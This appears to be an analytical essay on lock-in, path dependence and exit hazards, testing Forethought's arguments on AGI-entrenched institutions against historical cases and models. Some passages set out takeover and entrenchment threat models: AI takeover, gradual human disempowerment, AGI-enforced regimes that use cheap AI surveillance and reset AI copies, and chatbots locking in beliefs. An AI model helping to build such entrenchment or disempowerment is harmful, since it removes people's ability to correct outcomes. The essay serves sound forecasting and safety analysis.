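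A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire accountants again, but a whole society may not be able to go back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring human influence needs 2 units of resources at first and that this amount doubles every five years, while the resources people can use for this start at 100 units and halve every five years. After ten years, people need 8 units and have 25. After 15 years, they need 16 and have only 12.5. They would have lost the ability to go back between those dates, although nothing unusual happened in any particular year.

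Coordination would be harder than it was for the southern railways, each of which gained from the common gauge once the others had adopted it. A company that went back to human labour would lose business to competitors that kept cheaper AI, and even if every other company kept to an agreement to go back, it would be tempted to break it. Reversal would therefore need an authority that could enforce it, much as the Swedish state enforced the change of driving side. A government is the most obvious such authority, but it could not be relied on if it had stopped responding to voters.

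But disempowerment need not keep getting harder to reverse. AI systems that reliably served the public could help people organise, monitor officials and run services during a transition. People might also keep legal control over AI and its profits after they stopped doing most of the work. Someone who claims that disempowerment is irreversible needs to explain why these means would be unavailable or why nobody able to use them would want to.

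Researchers could get some evidence from small reversals today by studying organisations that have handed a task to AI and then tried to take it back. They could record how long it took, whether anyone still had the necessary skills and who resisted. If similar reversals became harder every year, the argument would look stronger. Growing use of AI would not by itself show that reversal is getting harder.

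### Human extinction

Extinction looks like the clearest case of irreversibility. No human would be left to learn from the mistake or correct it, and nobody could bring back the people who had died.

The loss of civilisation is less clearly irreversible. In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill argues that other species or civilisations might later take humanity's place. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would be more than 50% likely to rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos.

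With both probabilities at 50%, the chance that our part of the cosmos would stay empty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than if extinction always left the region empty, which matches his example.

These probabilities are rough judgements, because only one species on Earth has built a technological civilisation and nobody has observed an alien one. The first estimate does not apply if the catastrophe also kills most other mammals.

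The answer depends heavily on the time horizon and on which feature of the world is being considered. Over a thousand years, human extinction would almost certainly leave the Earth without a civilisation. Over hundreds of millions of years, another civilisation might arise and serve the same functions, though it would not be human and nobody would have decided to undo the loss. If such a replacement were certain and equally good, human extinction would still be irreversible but would have little effect on whether a good civilisation existed in the very long run.

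MacAskill points out that an AI takeover would probably leave a growing AI civilisation behind, even if the AI killed everyone. The long-term case for preventing a takeover therefore depends on judging that this civilisation would be worse than one people controlled. The fact that people could never regain control does not show which would be better.

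## How to test for lock-in, and why it need not be permanent

A change that people could easily undo may still last for a very long time, so lock-in needs a separate test. An analyst can test for it by estimating the chance that the feature ends in each year or decade, but first has to find out what the writer means by "lock-in", because at least four definitions are in use.

### Four definitions

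In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "lock-in" for the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, calls a feature locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, uses the word for any feature that stays stable for a long time. Many economists reserve it for markets that stay with an inferior product when a better one is available.

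| Definition | A dictator could free the country but never will | People need to eat | A good constitution beat several rivals and will last, though voters could amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: almost impossible to change | Not if the dictator counts | Yes | No |
| Finnveden and colleagues: uncertainty has fallen | Yes, if the country could have gone another way | No, nobody ever doubted it | Yes |
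| Formation Research: stable for a long time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economists: stuck with an inferior option | Yes | No | No |

In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill bases his objection to definitions like Ord's on the dictator case. Finnveden and colleagues have a related worry. An analyst applying Ord's definition must decide who has the option of making a change, which is hard if the beings in question were designed to dislike that change. Suppose AI officials look after a constitution they were built to revere. People could argue endlessly about whether these officials "can" amend it. It is better to ask how likely they are to amend it, because evidence could help answer that.

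MacAskill isn't fully satisfied with the other definitions either. If lock-in means that a state persists, a society that swings between boom and bust for ever would not count, although it could never leave the cycle. Nor would a moment that settles an outcome which only appears much later. He thinks that Finnveden and colleagues have the best definition, but that no clear line separates "notable" uncertainty from the ordinary kind. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", for effects that meet three conditions:

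- They could easily not have happened.
- They should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.
- They change how good we should expect the far future to be.

This term makes the comparison between histories explicit and allows for degrees. It is also narrower than path dependence in general, because an event that changed the whole future at random would not meet the last condition.

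The most practical way to test a claim of lock-in is to define lock-in as a fall in uncertainty over a stated period. A locked-in outcome doesn't have to be bad. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition treats a rash society that has fixed its first guess the same way as a thoughtful one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. The two deserve different responses, but the same method can be used to estimate how long each will last.

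### When lock-in implies path dependence

If lock-in means a fall in uncertainty, it also implies that the outcome varies between histories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that X is "one country dominates the world in 2100" and E is "one country reaches AGI two years before anyone else". An observer gives X a probability of 0.4 and E a probability of 0.3. If E happens, the observer will raise the probability of X to 0.9. The overall probability of X has to be the average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each one is:

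0.4 = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × P(X given not E).

The first product is 0.27, which leaves 0.13 for the second, so P(X given not E) is 0.13/0.7, or about 0.19. A world with the two-year lead has a 90% chance of ending up with a dominant country, compared with about 19% for a world without it. The same reasoning works for any numbers, because if one of two cases is above their average, the other must be below it.

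However, the event may predict the outcome without causing it. For example, a two-year lead might occur mostly in worlds where AI progress is extremely steep, and in those worlds some country might come to dominate even without the lead. The gap between 90% and 19% would still be real, but preventing the lead would not make dominance less likely.

Finnveden and colleagues partly avoid this problem by imagining an observer of millions of civilisations. This observer would already know, for example, how hard it is to align AI, so an experiment that revealed the answer would not count as a lock-in event. But the observer still treats some processes as random, and one random event can produce both the sign and the outcome. To rule this out, the analyst has to change the event while holding the earlier conditions fixed, as in the test for path dependence.

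Formation Research's definition does not imply this. The Biased Pólya urn ends up almost entirely brown in every run, whatever the early draws, and stays that way. So proving that an AI-run government would be stable does not show that anything we do now affects which government it will be.

### How long is long?

The *exit hazard* is the probability that a locked-in feature ends in a given period, such as a year. If the hazard is h every year, the chance that the feature survives n years is (1 − h)ⁿ.

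| Exit hazard per year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically never |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

A government with a 1% chance of falling each year would look very secure to anyone living under it, but it would probably be gone within 70 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk of falling would have to be more than 10,000 times lower. Evidence that a regime could last a lifetime is therefore very weak evidence that it could last as long as civilisation does.

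The hazard usually has several sources, and removing some leaves the rest. Suppose a dictatorship has a 0.5% chance each year of ending through a bad succession, 0.2% through revolt and 0.3% through invasion. If AI eliminated the risks from succession and revolt, the total annual risk would fall from 1% to 0.3%. The regime's chance of lasting a century would double to 74%, but its chance of lasting a thousand years would still be only 5%.

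Ending ageing may also affect some dictatorships more than others. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before old age matters, while regimes that survive other threats change most when a leader dies. An immortal leader would then help preserve the most durable dictatorships much more than the typical one.

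### Lock-in escape velocity

The figures above assume the hazard never changes. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", rulers keep lowering it, over periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on. He says survival is very likely in each period but gives no number. Suppose the chance of failure in the first period is 10%. The table compares two possibilities for later periods.

| Periods completed | Years since the start | Survival if the chance of failure halves each period | Survival if it stays at 10% per period |
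|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 83% | 73% |
| 5 | 310 | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81% | 35% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 81% | 12% |
| No limit | For ever | 81% | 0% |

After 70 years the two regimes look much alike, because both have been very likely to survive each period. But the regime whose chance of failure keeps halving will probably last for ever, while the one whose chance stays at 10% will certainly end at some point.

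A regime has a positive probability of surviving permanently only if its chances of failure in each period, given that it has survived until then, add up to a finite total and none of them equals 1. In the halving case they add up to 0.2. If they stay at 0.1, the total grows without limit. The total can also grow without limit when the chance of failure keeps falling towards zero. This happens if the chance is 0.1 divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), so the regime eventually falls. If the chance is instead 0.1 divided by the square of that number, the total is finite and the regime has an 84% chance of lasting for ever.

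This condition is hard to meet, because each period is twice as long as the one before. To halve the chance of failure per period, the regime must cut its yearly hazard to a quarter. If it can't reduce some source of risk, it will eventually fall. A yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, for example, adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of failure in the first decade. But the fifteenth period lasts almost 164,000 years, and the same yearly risk gives the regime an 81% chance of falling during it.

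The argument is still strong for shorter horizons. In the right-hand column, the regime has a better than even chance of lasting 310 years, which would matter a great deal to everyone living under it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a gradual approach makes lock-in easier to begin. The rulers don't have to secure all the stability at once or have all the technology at the start, and they can decide later exactly what to preserve. Lock-in may therefore not happen on any particular date.

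An analyst testing a claim of escape velocity should therefore list the sources of risk and ask how fast each could fall. Evidence that rulers usually want to stay in power supports the claim only for the first few periods.

### Could institutions run by AGI last?

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed argument that the hazard could fall far enough. They go through what has ended governments and argue that AGI could remove most of those causes.

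People change an institution's values as they pass them on, but software can be copied exactly, and a computer can correct errors by comparing several copies. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of holding an error at a certain point. Taking the majority answer from three copies reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03%, and using five reduces it to about 0.001%. Storing the copies in different places also protects them from local disasters.

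The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Extra copies do not reduce a 1 in 10,000 chance that a bad update corrupts every copy in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues make the same point about a meteor that hits a computer and damages all its data at once.

An AI's goals can change as it learns, even if its original values are stored perfectly. An institution built to preserve democracy might have to decide whether AI systems should vote, and thinking about that could change its idea of what democracy is. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original AI for important decisions, so that those decisions reflect the original values. The copy would need to be told what had changed in the world, and the choice of what to tell it could bias its judgement. The institution could therefore start many copies, brief them differently and see whether they agree.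 If they don't, it could choose an option that is safe but not ideal, and in an extreme case it could ban whole areas of philosophy.

AI systems need not age or die, so an institution run by them would not have to pass to a new generation with different views. If they did all its essential work, including the work of soldiers and police, it would have no human supporters who could desert it.

**Dominance.** An institution with overwhelming economic and military power could watch everyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues noted that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent a computer that probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would be less than $900, and past prices have fallen by between 6 and 300 times per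 decade. (This assumes that AI can do the job with that much computing power.)

These steps support each other, but most of them rely on dominance. An institution that bans philosophy or repeatedly resets its AI systems will probably learn more slowly than its rivals. It can do so safely only if no rival is strong enough to take advantage. MacAskill thinks that lock-in could also occur without a single dominant power, if two countries bound themselves with a treaty enforced by AGI, or if defending territory became so much easier than attacking it that nobody could gain by conquest.

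Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption are solid. They are less sure that AI can be aligned with the institution's values and stay aligned, because they can't show they have identified every cause of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by giving up economic growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for trillions of years. They also accept that, in a very centralised world, a flaw in computer security might cause worldwide damage.

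These are probabilities that such an institution is possible. Forecasting lock-in requires combining them with the chance that a group powerful enough to build one appears, wants to build it and succeeds. Someone could accept every technical step and still think the overall probability is small.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson raised several objections to this kind of argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He thinks immortality adds much less stability than people suppose. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal, and software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't die.

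Finnveden and colleagues can reply that no company has ever been able to bring back its founders, unchanged, to judge every important decision. The reply is less convincing about software, because programs often stop working when the hardware and other programs around them change. An institution can avoid this by freezing its whole environment, but if it wants to keep learning, it has to update its systems, and each update could change its values. So Hanson's objection is strongest against the idea of a society that is both locked in and dynamic.

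Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover, since a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. Finnveden and colleagues assume a dominant institution in this part of their argument, so they don't claim otherwise. MacAskill does expect one country or coalition to become dominant. He and Hanson disagree about feedback, since Hanson doubts that one AI system or project could race ahead of everyone else. If Hanson is right, competition will continue, and the methods that depend on dominance will not be available.

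He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would meet aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in, and they use the term for anything that lasts at least millions of years and greatly affects the value of the future. This leaves little to dispute, because the difference between a billion years and forever matters for almost no practical purpose.

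Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's remedy, which is to build institutions that could hold off lock-in while humanity reflects on its values, perhaps for centuries. Hanson warns that any power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself lock values in, and probably faster than competition would. MacAskill concedes much of this in his book, where he writes that people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, a tension he calls the "lock-in paradox". A proposal to protect reflection should therefore face the same test as any other lasting institution, which is to estimate how likely people are to be able to end it.

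### Did typists get stuck with the wrong keyboard?

Nobody has observed an AGI-run institution, so the evidence on lock-in comes from much smaller cases. The most famous is the QWERTY keyboard. It has clearly persisted, but economists have argued for decades, mostly about whether it is inferior.

David described QWERTY as an inferior standard that survived because typists and employers could not coordinate a move to a better one. He repeated a claim that the cost of retraining a typist on the best-known alternative, designed by August Dvorak in the 1930s, was recovered within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence in typing experiments or ergonomists' studies that QWERTY was worse, and concluded that it was about as good as any other design.

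Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three claims that people often treat as one. It uses the example of the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video recorders, which VHS won.

- *First-degree path dependence* does no harm. If the two formats were equally good, chance may have chosen VHS, but nobody lost by it.
- *Second-degree path dependence* leads to regret. Beta might have turned out better in ways that nobody could have known when people were choosing.
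- *Third-degree path dependence* is an avoidable mistake. Most buyers might have preferred Beta at the time without knowing that others did too, or everyone might gain by switching today and yet fail to do so.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that first- and second-degree path dependence are common. They doubt the third degree, since they expect someone to arrange any move worth making. Their reasoning sets a high standard for economists who believe that markets fail, but it offers little reassurance to someone worried about lock-in of values, because an outcome can last for centuries without being a mistake in their sense. For example, a future that people came to regret because of facts they couldn't have known would be second-degree path dependence.

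*The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested the coordination problem in the laboratory. Participants chose repeatedly between two trading platforms that were more valuable when the right partners used them. Sometimes only the worse platform was available at first. According to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), participants never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty rounds of competition.

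This result proved fragile. *Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) used the same game with students in Norway. Each market had four players, two of each type, much like two buyers and two sellers. Players wanted to be where the other type was and to have little competition from their own. All four had to use one platform for five periods, then could choose freely for ten. In the version where the starting platform was the worse one, the better platform's share soon exceeded 80%, as in the earlier study.

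Heggedal and Helland then raised one payoff from 13 points to 24, for a player who shared the inferior platform with both players of the other type and no competitor. This did not change the possible stable outcomes or their ranking. Yet the better platform's share in the last ten periods was below 30%. The players seem to have learned from their own past rewards, so an occasional high payoff drew them back to the inferior platform. Heggedal and Helland also found that players were less likely to settle on the better platform if the inferior one had started with a monopoly.

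Together, these experiments suggest that a head start alone isn't enough to lock people into a bad option, though it can be when the rewards point the wrong way. They are weak evidence about QWERTY itself, because the participants chose again every period and had no skills to relearn, whereas a typist who switched had to give up years of practice.

QWERTY became the standard in the 1890s and is still the usual layout for English, whichever side is right about its quality. It has also moved to phones, where hardly anyone types with ten fingers. It became locked in by Finnveden and colleagues' definition, but it is doubtful that it did by the economists' definition. An analyst who cites Liebowitz and Margolis to show that lock-in is rare should check which definition is at issue.

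### How Britain stopped burning coal

Coal power in Britain shows that a feature that looks locked in can end. London had a public coal-fired power station at Holborn Viaduct in 1882, and by 1950 coal generated well over 90% of the country's electricity. Mines, railways, power stations and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on one another. Coal still supplied about two-thirds of electricity in 1990 and about 40% in 2012. The last coal-fired power station, at Ratcliffe-on-Soar, closed on 30 September 2024.

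Several developments together ended coal power in Britain. Companies built many gas-fired stations in the 1990s, after the government privatised the industry. European pollution rules later made owners choose between fitting expensive equipment and closing old plants. From 2013, a British carbon tax made coal more expensive relative to gas. Wind and solar power also grew, and in 2015 the government announced that it intended to close all remaining coal stations. Coal power had already lasted a hundred years by 1982, so a long period without change doesn't show that the hazard will stay low.

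The change was easier than replacing a keyboard or a railway gauge. Electricity from gas travels along the same wires and runs the same kettles, so customers didn't have to do anything. Each company could close a plant without waiting for others. This suggests asking of any claimed lock-in whether people can leave one at a time or must all move together.

The choice of feature matters here too. Britain stopped using coal for electricity, but it replaced much of it with gas, another fossil fuel. Someone who had predicted in 1990 that fossil fuels would still generate a large part of Britain's electricity in 2024 would have been right.

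Coal is an imperfect guide to political lock-in. The coal industry had influence, but it could not stop voters from caring about pollution or a government from taxing it. An institution run by AGI might control the people and organisations that would otherwise end it. The coal case shows that strong economic ties need not last, but it does not show what would happen if the institution could also suppress its opponents.

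### Can chatbots lock in beliefs?

Beliefs may be easier to lock in than machines, because people can hold a false belief without knowing they have made a choice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which chatbots learn from users and users learn from chatbots. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

In their model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making imperfect measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁ (lambda), and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as their own. The group eventually finds the truth if

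(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ ≤ 1.

Above 1, it becomes more and more confident in a false answer. With 100 people and equal weights, the threshold is a weight of only 0.1.

The product on the left measures how much a piece of evidence counts after one trip from the people to the AI and back. If it is 0.9, the evidence counts 0.9 times as much after one trip, 0.81 times as much after two, and so on. Its total weight can't exceed ten times the original, so early measurements end up with no more influence than later ones and the errors average out. If the product is 1.1, the evidence counts for more on every trip. This positive feedback produces long-run path dependence, because the oldest measurements always outweigh the newest and the group never recovers from early bad luck.

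Even so, the false belief lasts only while trust stays high. Suppose 100 people and the AI begin with weights of 0.12, for a product of 1.44. If they later reduce both weights to 0.09, the product falls to 0.81. The influence of the old evidence then fades as new measurements arrive, and under the same equations the group returns to the truth. The exit hazard therefore depends on how likely people are to notice that the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues also mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data could work against lock-in.

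To see how this might happen in ordinary language, they simulated 100 people and a trusted authority, all played by a small AI model. The authority read everyone's opinion on a controversial topic and reported a summary, and the people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can operate in words as well as in equations, but no new evidence arrived during it, and AI systems playing people may be more easily led than people are. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

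Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in real conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They mainly measured the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, which fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They then checked whether the trend turned downwards when a new version of a model replaced an old one, since most other influences would change more smoothly. On the main measure, it did after all three updates they could test, although other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for one of them. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

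Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and are not sure why the drops occurred. People may have used the new versions for different tasks, for example. The researchers also describe a loss of diversity as a weaker condition than lock-in. A year of data can show that ideas are becoming more alike, but not that they will stay that way.

Better evidence would show whether the effect persists after the influence stops. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites work in which people's output remained more uniform after they lost access to AI help. That is closer to lock-in, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last for years. The paper also finds that a wider variety of AI agents and collaboration in smaller steps can help preserve diversity. The loss of diversity may therefore depend partly on how companies design their products.

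A personal AI assistant could also slow changes in values by helping people act on the values they used to have. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a user whose values adjust to changing conditions while an assistant pulls them back towards its picture of the user, which it updates with a delay as the user changes.

In the simplest case, with no social influence and steadily changing conditions, their equations give a fixed lag between the user's values and the ones that would suit current conditions:

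lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/m).

Here v is how fast conditions change, w is how quickly the user learns from experience, α (alpha) is the strength of the assistant's pull, and m is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, a user without an assistant lags 0.1 behind conditions, or ten steps. An assistant with α = 0.2 and m = 0.05 increases the lag to 0.5, or fifty steps. If m rises to 0.4, the lag falls to 0.15.

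In this case the user's values never stop changing, so "delay" describes the result better than "lock-in". The risk is greater if people stop learning from experience, because then nothing pulls their values towards current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a trust trap, in which a user and an assistant who agree with each other may keep relying on each other while both lose touch with the world. They conclude that assistants should adapt as their users' values change. An assistant that adapts quickly would hold people back less, though it could still reinforce whatever they currently believe.

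### Commitments that expire

If people have to make some arrangement before they know enough to choose well, they can at least give it an end date. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set time, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The limit could also be an amount of computation, which would make sense if AI systems thought so fast that decades' worth of decisions fitted into a few months. He thinks expiry dates are especially useful for decisions about AI rights and space resources, where nobody yet knows the right policy.

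Making rules temporary is an old idea. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. After five years its members began negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

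An expiry date adds to the exit hazard at regular intervals. If a law comes up for renewal every 20 years and people have a 10% chance of refusing each time, it has a 59% chance of surviving five renewals and less than a 1% chance of surviving fifty. But renewal may become a formality. If the chance of refusal halves each time, the law has an 81% chance of lasting for ever, like the regime that reached escape velocity. So whoever designs the clause needs to ask whether later generations will be able to refuse.

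If a treaty on AI weapons would vanish on its expiry date, its members might renew even very bad terms because they fear having no treaty. A short automatic extension while they negotiated a replacement would make it safer to refuse renewal. Those in power might also cancel the expiry clause before it takes effect. AGI might help prevent this, since a system that can enforce a constitution indefinitely could also enforce its end date, provided the people who control the system do not rewrite its instructions.

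Expiry dates have a drawback when the law is good. A guarantee of basic rights that needs a new vote every 20 years gives its opponents a regular chance to remove it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that some institutions should resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A country could apply this by protecting the right to vote more strongly than the laws people vote on, so a later generation could still end an arrangement that had turned out badly.

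## How to forecast with the four tests kept apart

In a forecast, an expiry date changes only the exit hazard, not how fast AI improves or which country is ahead. Each of the four tests also informs a different part of the forecast, so evidence from only one test can fill in only one part.

| Finding | What a forecaster can predict from it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | How fast something will change, and whether growth will speed up or level off | Who will come out ahead, and for how long |
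| Path dependence | A wide spread of outcomes as seen today, with odds that early events can shift | How long any one outcome will last |
| Lock-in | A narrow spread after some event, for a stated period | Whether anyone could end it on purpose |
| Irreversibility | Which mistakes nobody will correct within the period | How likely those mistakes are, and whether the result will end by itself |

If the outcome in 2100 is path dependent, with events in the 2030s that could send it either way, a forecaster today should spread probability widely across the possible outcomes. If one of those events then locks in an outcome, the forecaster should narrow that spread. Anyone who uses both ideas in an argument has to state the date or kind of event at which the forecast narrows.

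Early events usually change the odds without settling the result. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, distinguishes early path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions, a property of chaotic systems in which a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different course. His example of early path dependence is the common law, where courts give weight to earlier decisions but sometimes overturn them, so an early ruling makes similar rulings more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Unless there is evidence of something stronger, a forecaster should treat an early lead in AI the same way.

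### A model with two blocs

Suppose two blocs of countries, A and B, compete to dominate the world. In each year of open competition, A has a 4% chance of becoming dominant and B has a 2% chance. A dominant bloc has a 1% chance each year of losing its position, which returns the world to open competition. These numbers are illustrative.

To find A's chance of being dominant next year, multiply its chance this year by 0.99 and add 0.04 times the chance that the world is in open competition. If A is dominant today, its chance is 99% after one year and 98.05% after two. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that A is dominant at later dates:

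| Years from now | If A is dominant today | If B is dominant today | If nobody is dominant today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 1% | 29% |
| 50 | 78% | 17% | 56% |
| 100 | 69% | 33% | 57% |
| 500 | 57.4% | 56.7% | 57.1% |

Which bloc was dominant at the start matters a great deal after 50 years but hardly at all after 500. History can therefore determine outcomes over a century without determining them over a millennium.

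The gap between the two starting points equals the chance that the original bloc has not yet fallen, because once it falls, the world returns to open competition regardless of which bloc it was. That chance is 0.99ⁿ after n years, so the gap is 61 percentage points after 50 years and less than one point after 500.

If the exit hazard is zero, the gap never closes. A's chance of being dominant stays at 100% if A began dominant and at 0% if B did. If the two start in open competition, A eventually wins two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and the winner stays dominant permanently.

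The long-run figures can be a poor guide to the near future, even when they are correct. Page mentions the American quarters that honour the fifty states in the order they joined the Union. If the Mint kept repeating the sequence, each state would have a 2% share in the long run, but anyone who knew the latest coin could name the next one. Similarly, the 57% figure for A is of little use to someone who can see that B is dominant and wants to forecast the next ten years.

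Feedback affects the 4% and 2% annual chances that A or B becomes dominant. If faster AI progress tripled both, the average wait for a dominant bloc would fall from about 17 years to about 6, but A would still be twice as likely as B to come first, and the gap after 50 years would still be 61 points. If feedback tripled only A's chance, A would be six times as likely as B to come first. In both cases the exit hazard would stay at 1%. Evidence that AI research speeds itself up is therefore a reason to expect dominance sooner, and sometimes to change the odds on who gets it, but it doesn't show on its own that dominance will last longer.

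The test for path dependence measures the gap between the columns at the chosen horizon. The test for lock-in measures how much the forecast narrows once a bloc becomes dominant. With a hazard of 1%, A's chance of being dominant in 50 years rises from 56% to 78% once A becomes dominant, so the forecast narrows only modestly. With a hazard of 0.1%, that chance would rise to more than 95%.

Irreversibility depends on what people could do about the hazard. Suppose that A's rule turns out badly and that the other countries, acting together, could raise the hazard to 10% a year. A's rule would then have a 65% chance of falling within ten years, compared with about 10% if they did nothing. If nobody is able and willing to raise the hazard, the mistake cannot be corrected, although A will still probably lose its position within 70 years.

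### When nobody knows the exit hazard

In practice, a forecaster doesn't know the exit hazard and has to consider several possible values. Averaging those values gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard should work out the chance of survival for each possible hazard and average those chances, not the hazards themselves. Suppose the forecaster thinks a bloc's hazard is equally likely to be zero or 1% a year. The bloc is certain to last 500 years if the hazard is zero and has a 0.7% chance if it is 1%, so its overall chance is just over 50%. Using the average hazard of 0.5% would give only 8%.

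The further ahead a forecast goes, the more it depends on the lowest hazard the forecaster takes seriously. Someone who gives a 5% chance to a hazard of zero must give at least a 5% chance to dominance that lasts a million years. Two people can agree almost exactly about the next century and disagree sharply about the next million years because one thinks a hazard of zero is possible and the other doesn't.

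### What fifty quiet years prove

Fifty years of survival is weak evidence that a regime's hazard is zero. A regime with zero hazard was certain to last that long, but one with a hazard of 1% a year still had a 60.5% chance, so survival is only 1.65 times as likely under zero hazard as under 1%. Someone who began with a 10% probability for zero and 90% for 1% should now have about 16% for zero.

The record is also compatible with much higher hazards, up to 5.8% a year at 95% confidence, because a regime with that hazard has a 5% chance of surviving 50 years. (Dividing 3 by the number of quiet years gives approximately the same limit.) It takes about 300 quiet years to favour a hazard of zero over 1% by a factor of 20, and about 3,000 to favour zero over 0.1% by the same factor.

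Fifty years without a collapse are better evidence against fragility than for permanence. Such a record is nearly 200 times as likely if the hazard is zero as it is if the hazard is 10% a year. So a long record can show that a regime is unlikely to collapse next year, but it barely helps to distinguish a regime that will last for centuries from one that will last for ever.

Adding similar cases lowers the upper limit on the hazard. If ten similar regimes each lasted 50 years, that makes 500 years without a collapse, and the upper limit drops to about 0.6% a year. This works only if the regimes are alike and don't all depend on the same protector or the same lucky period of peace. The analyst also has to count the regimes that failed. If 100 regimes each have a 2% chance of falling each year, about 36 will still be standing after 50 years. Someone who studied only those 36 would conclude that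 this kind of regime never falls.

### Is past instability a fair guide?

Most governments have not lasted, so a forecaster could estimate the exit hazard from how often they fell in the past. But AI may remove what made them fall, which would make that estimate too high.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought, examines why past regimes ended. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because it lost a war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it. The paper also cites Bryan Caplan's argument that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A single world government would have no foreign armies or richer neighbours, so these cases are a poor guide to how long it would last.

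Past collapses are a much better guide to a world in which one bloc is dominant but others survive than to a world with no rivals. They are a fair guide to the extent that what ended earlier regimes could also end this one. A forecaster can sort past collapses by cause, drop those that could not happen again, and estimate the risk of collapse from the rest. This requires evidence that each dropped cause has really gone. Defenders have had the advantage in war before, for example in the ages of castles and of trenches, and each time attackers found a way to overcome it.

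In the Forethought essay on path dependence, MacAskill replies to people who expect the old instability to continue by comparing history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will. A roulette ball settles because friction slows it down, so someone who uses the comparison has to say what is slowing history down. MacAskill's answer is that people will eventually have invented nearly everything there is to invent, and new technology will then stop upsetting the balance of power. That may be a long way off, and until then AI could make the upsets more frequent.

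Finnveden and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. AI could think much faster than people, and if wars and shifts of power sped up to match, people would see a lot of turmoil in a single year. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, MacAskill imagines a hundred years of past technological change happening in ten. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day, and there would have been a nuclear close call every year.

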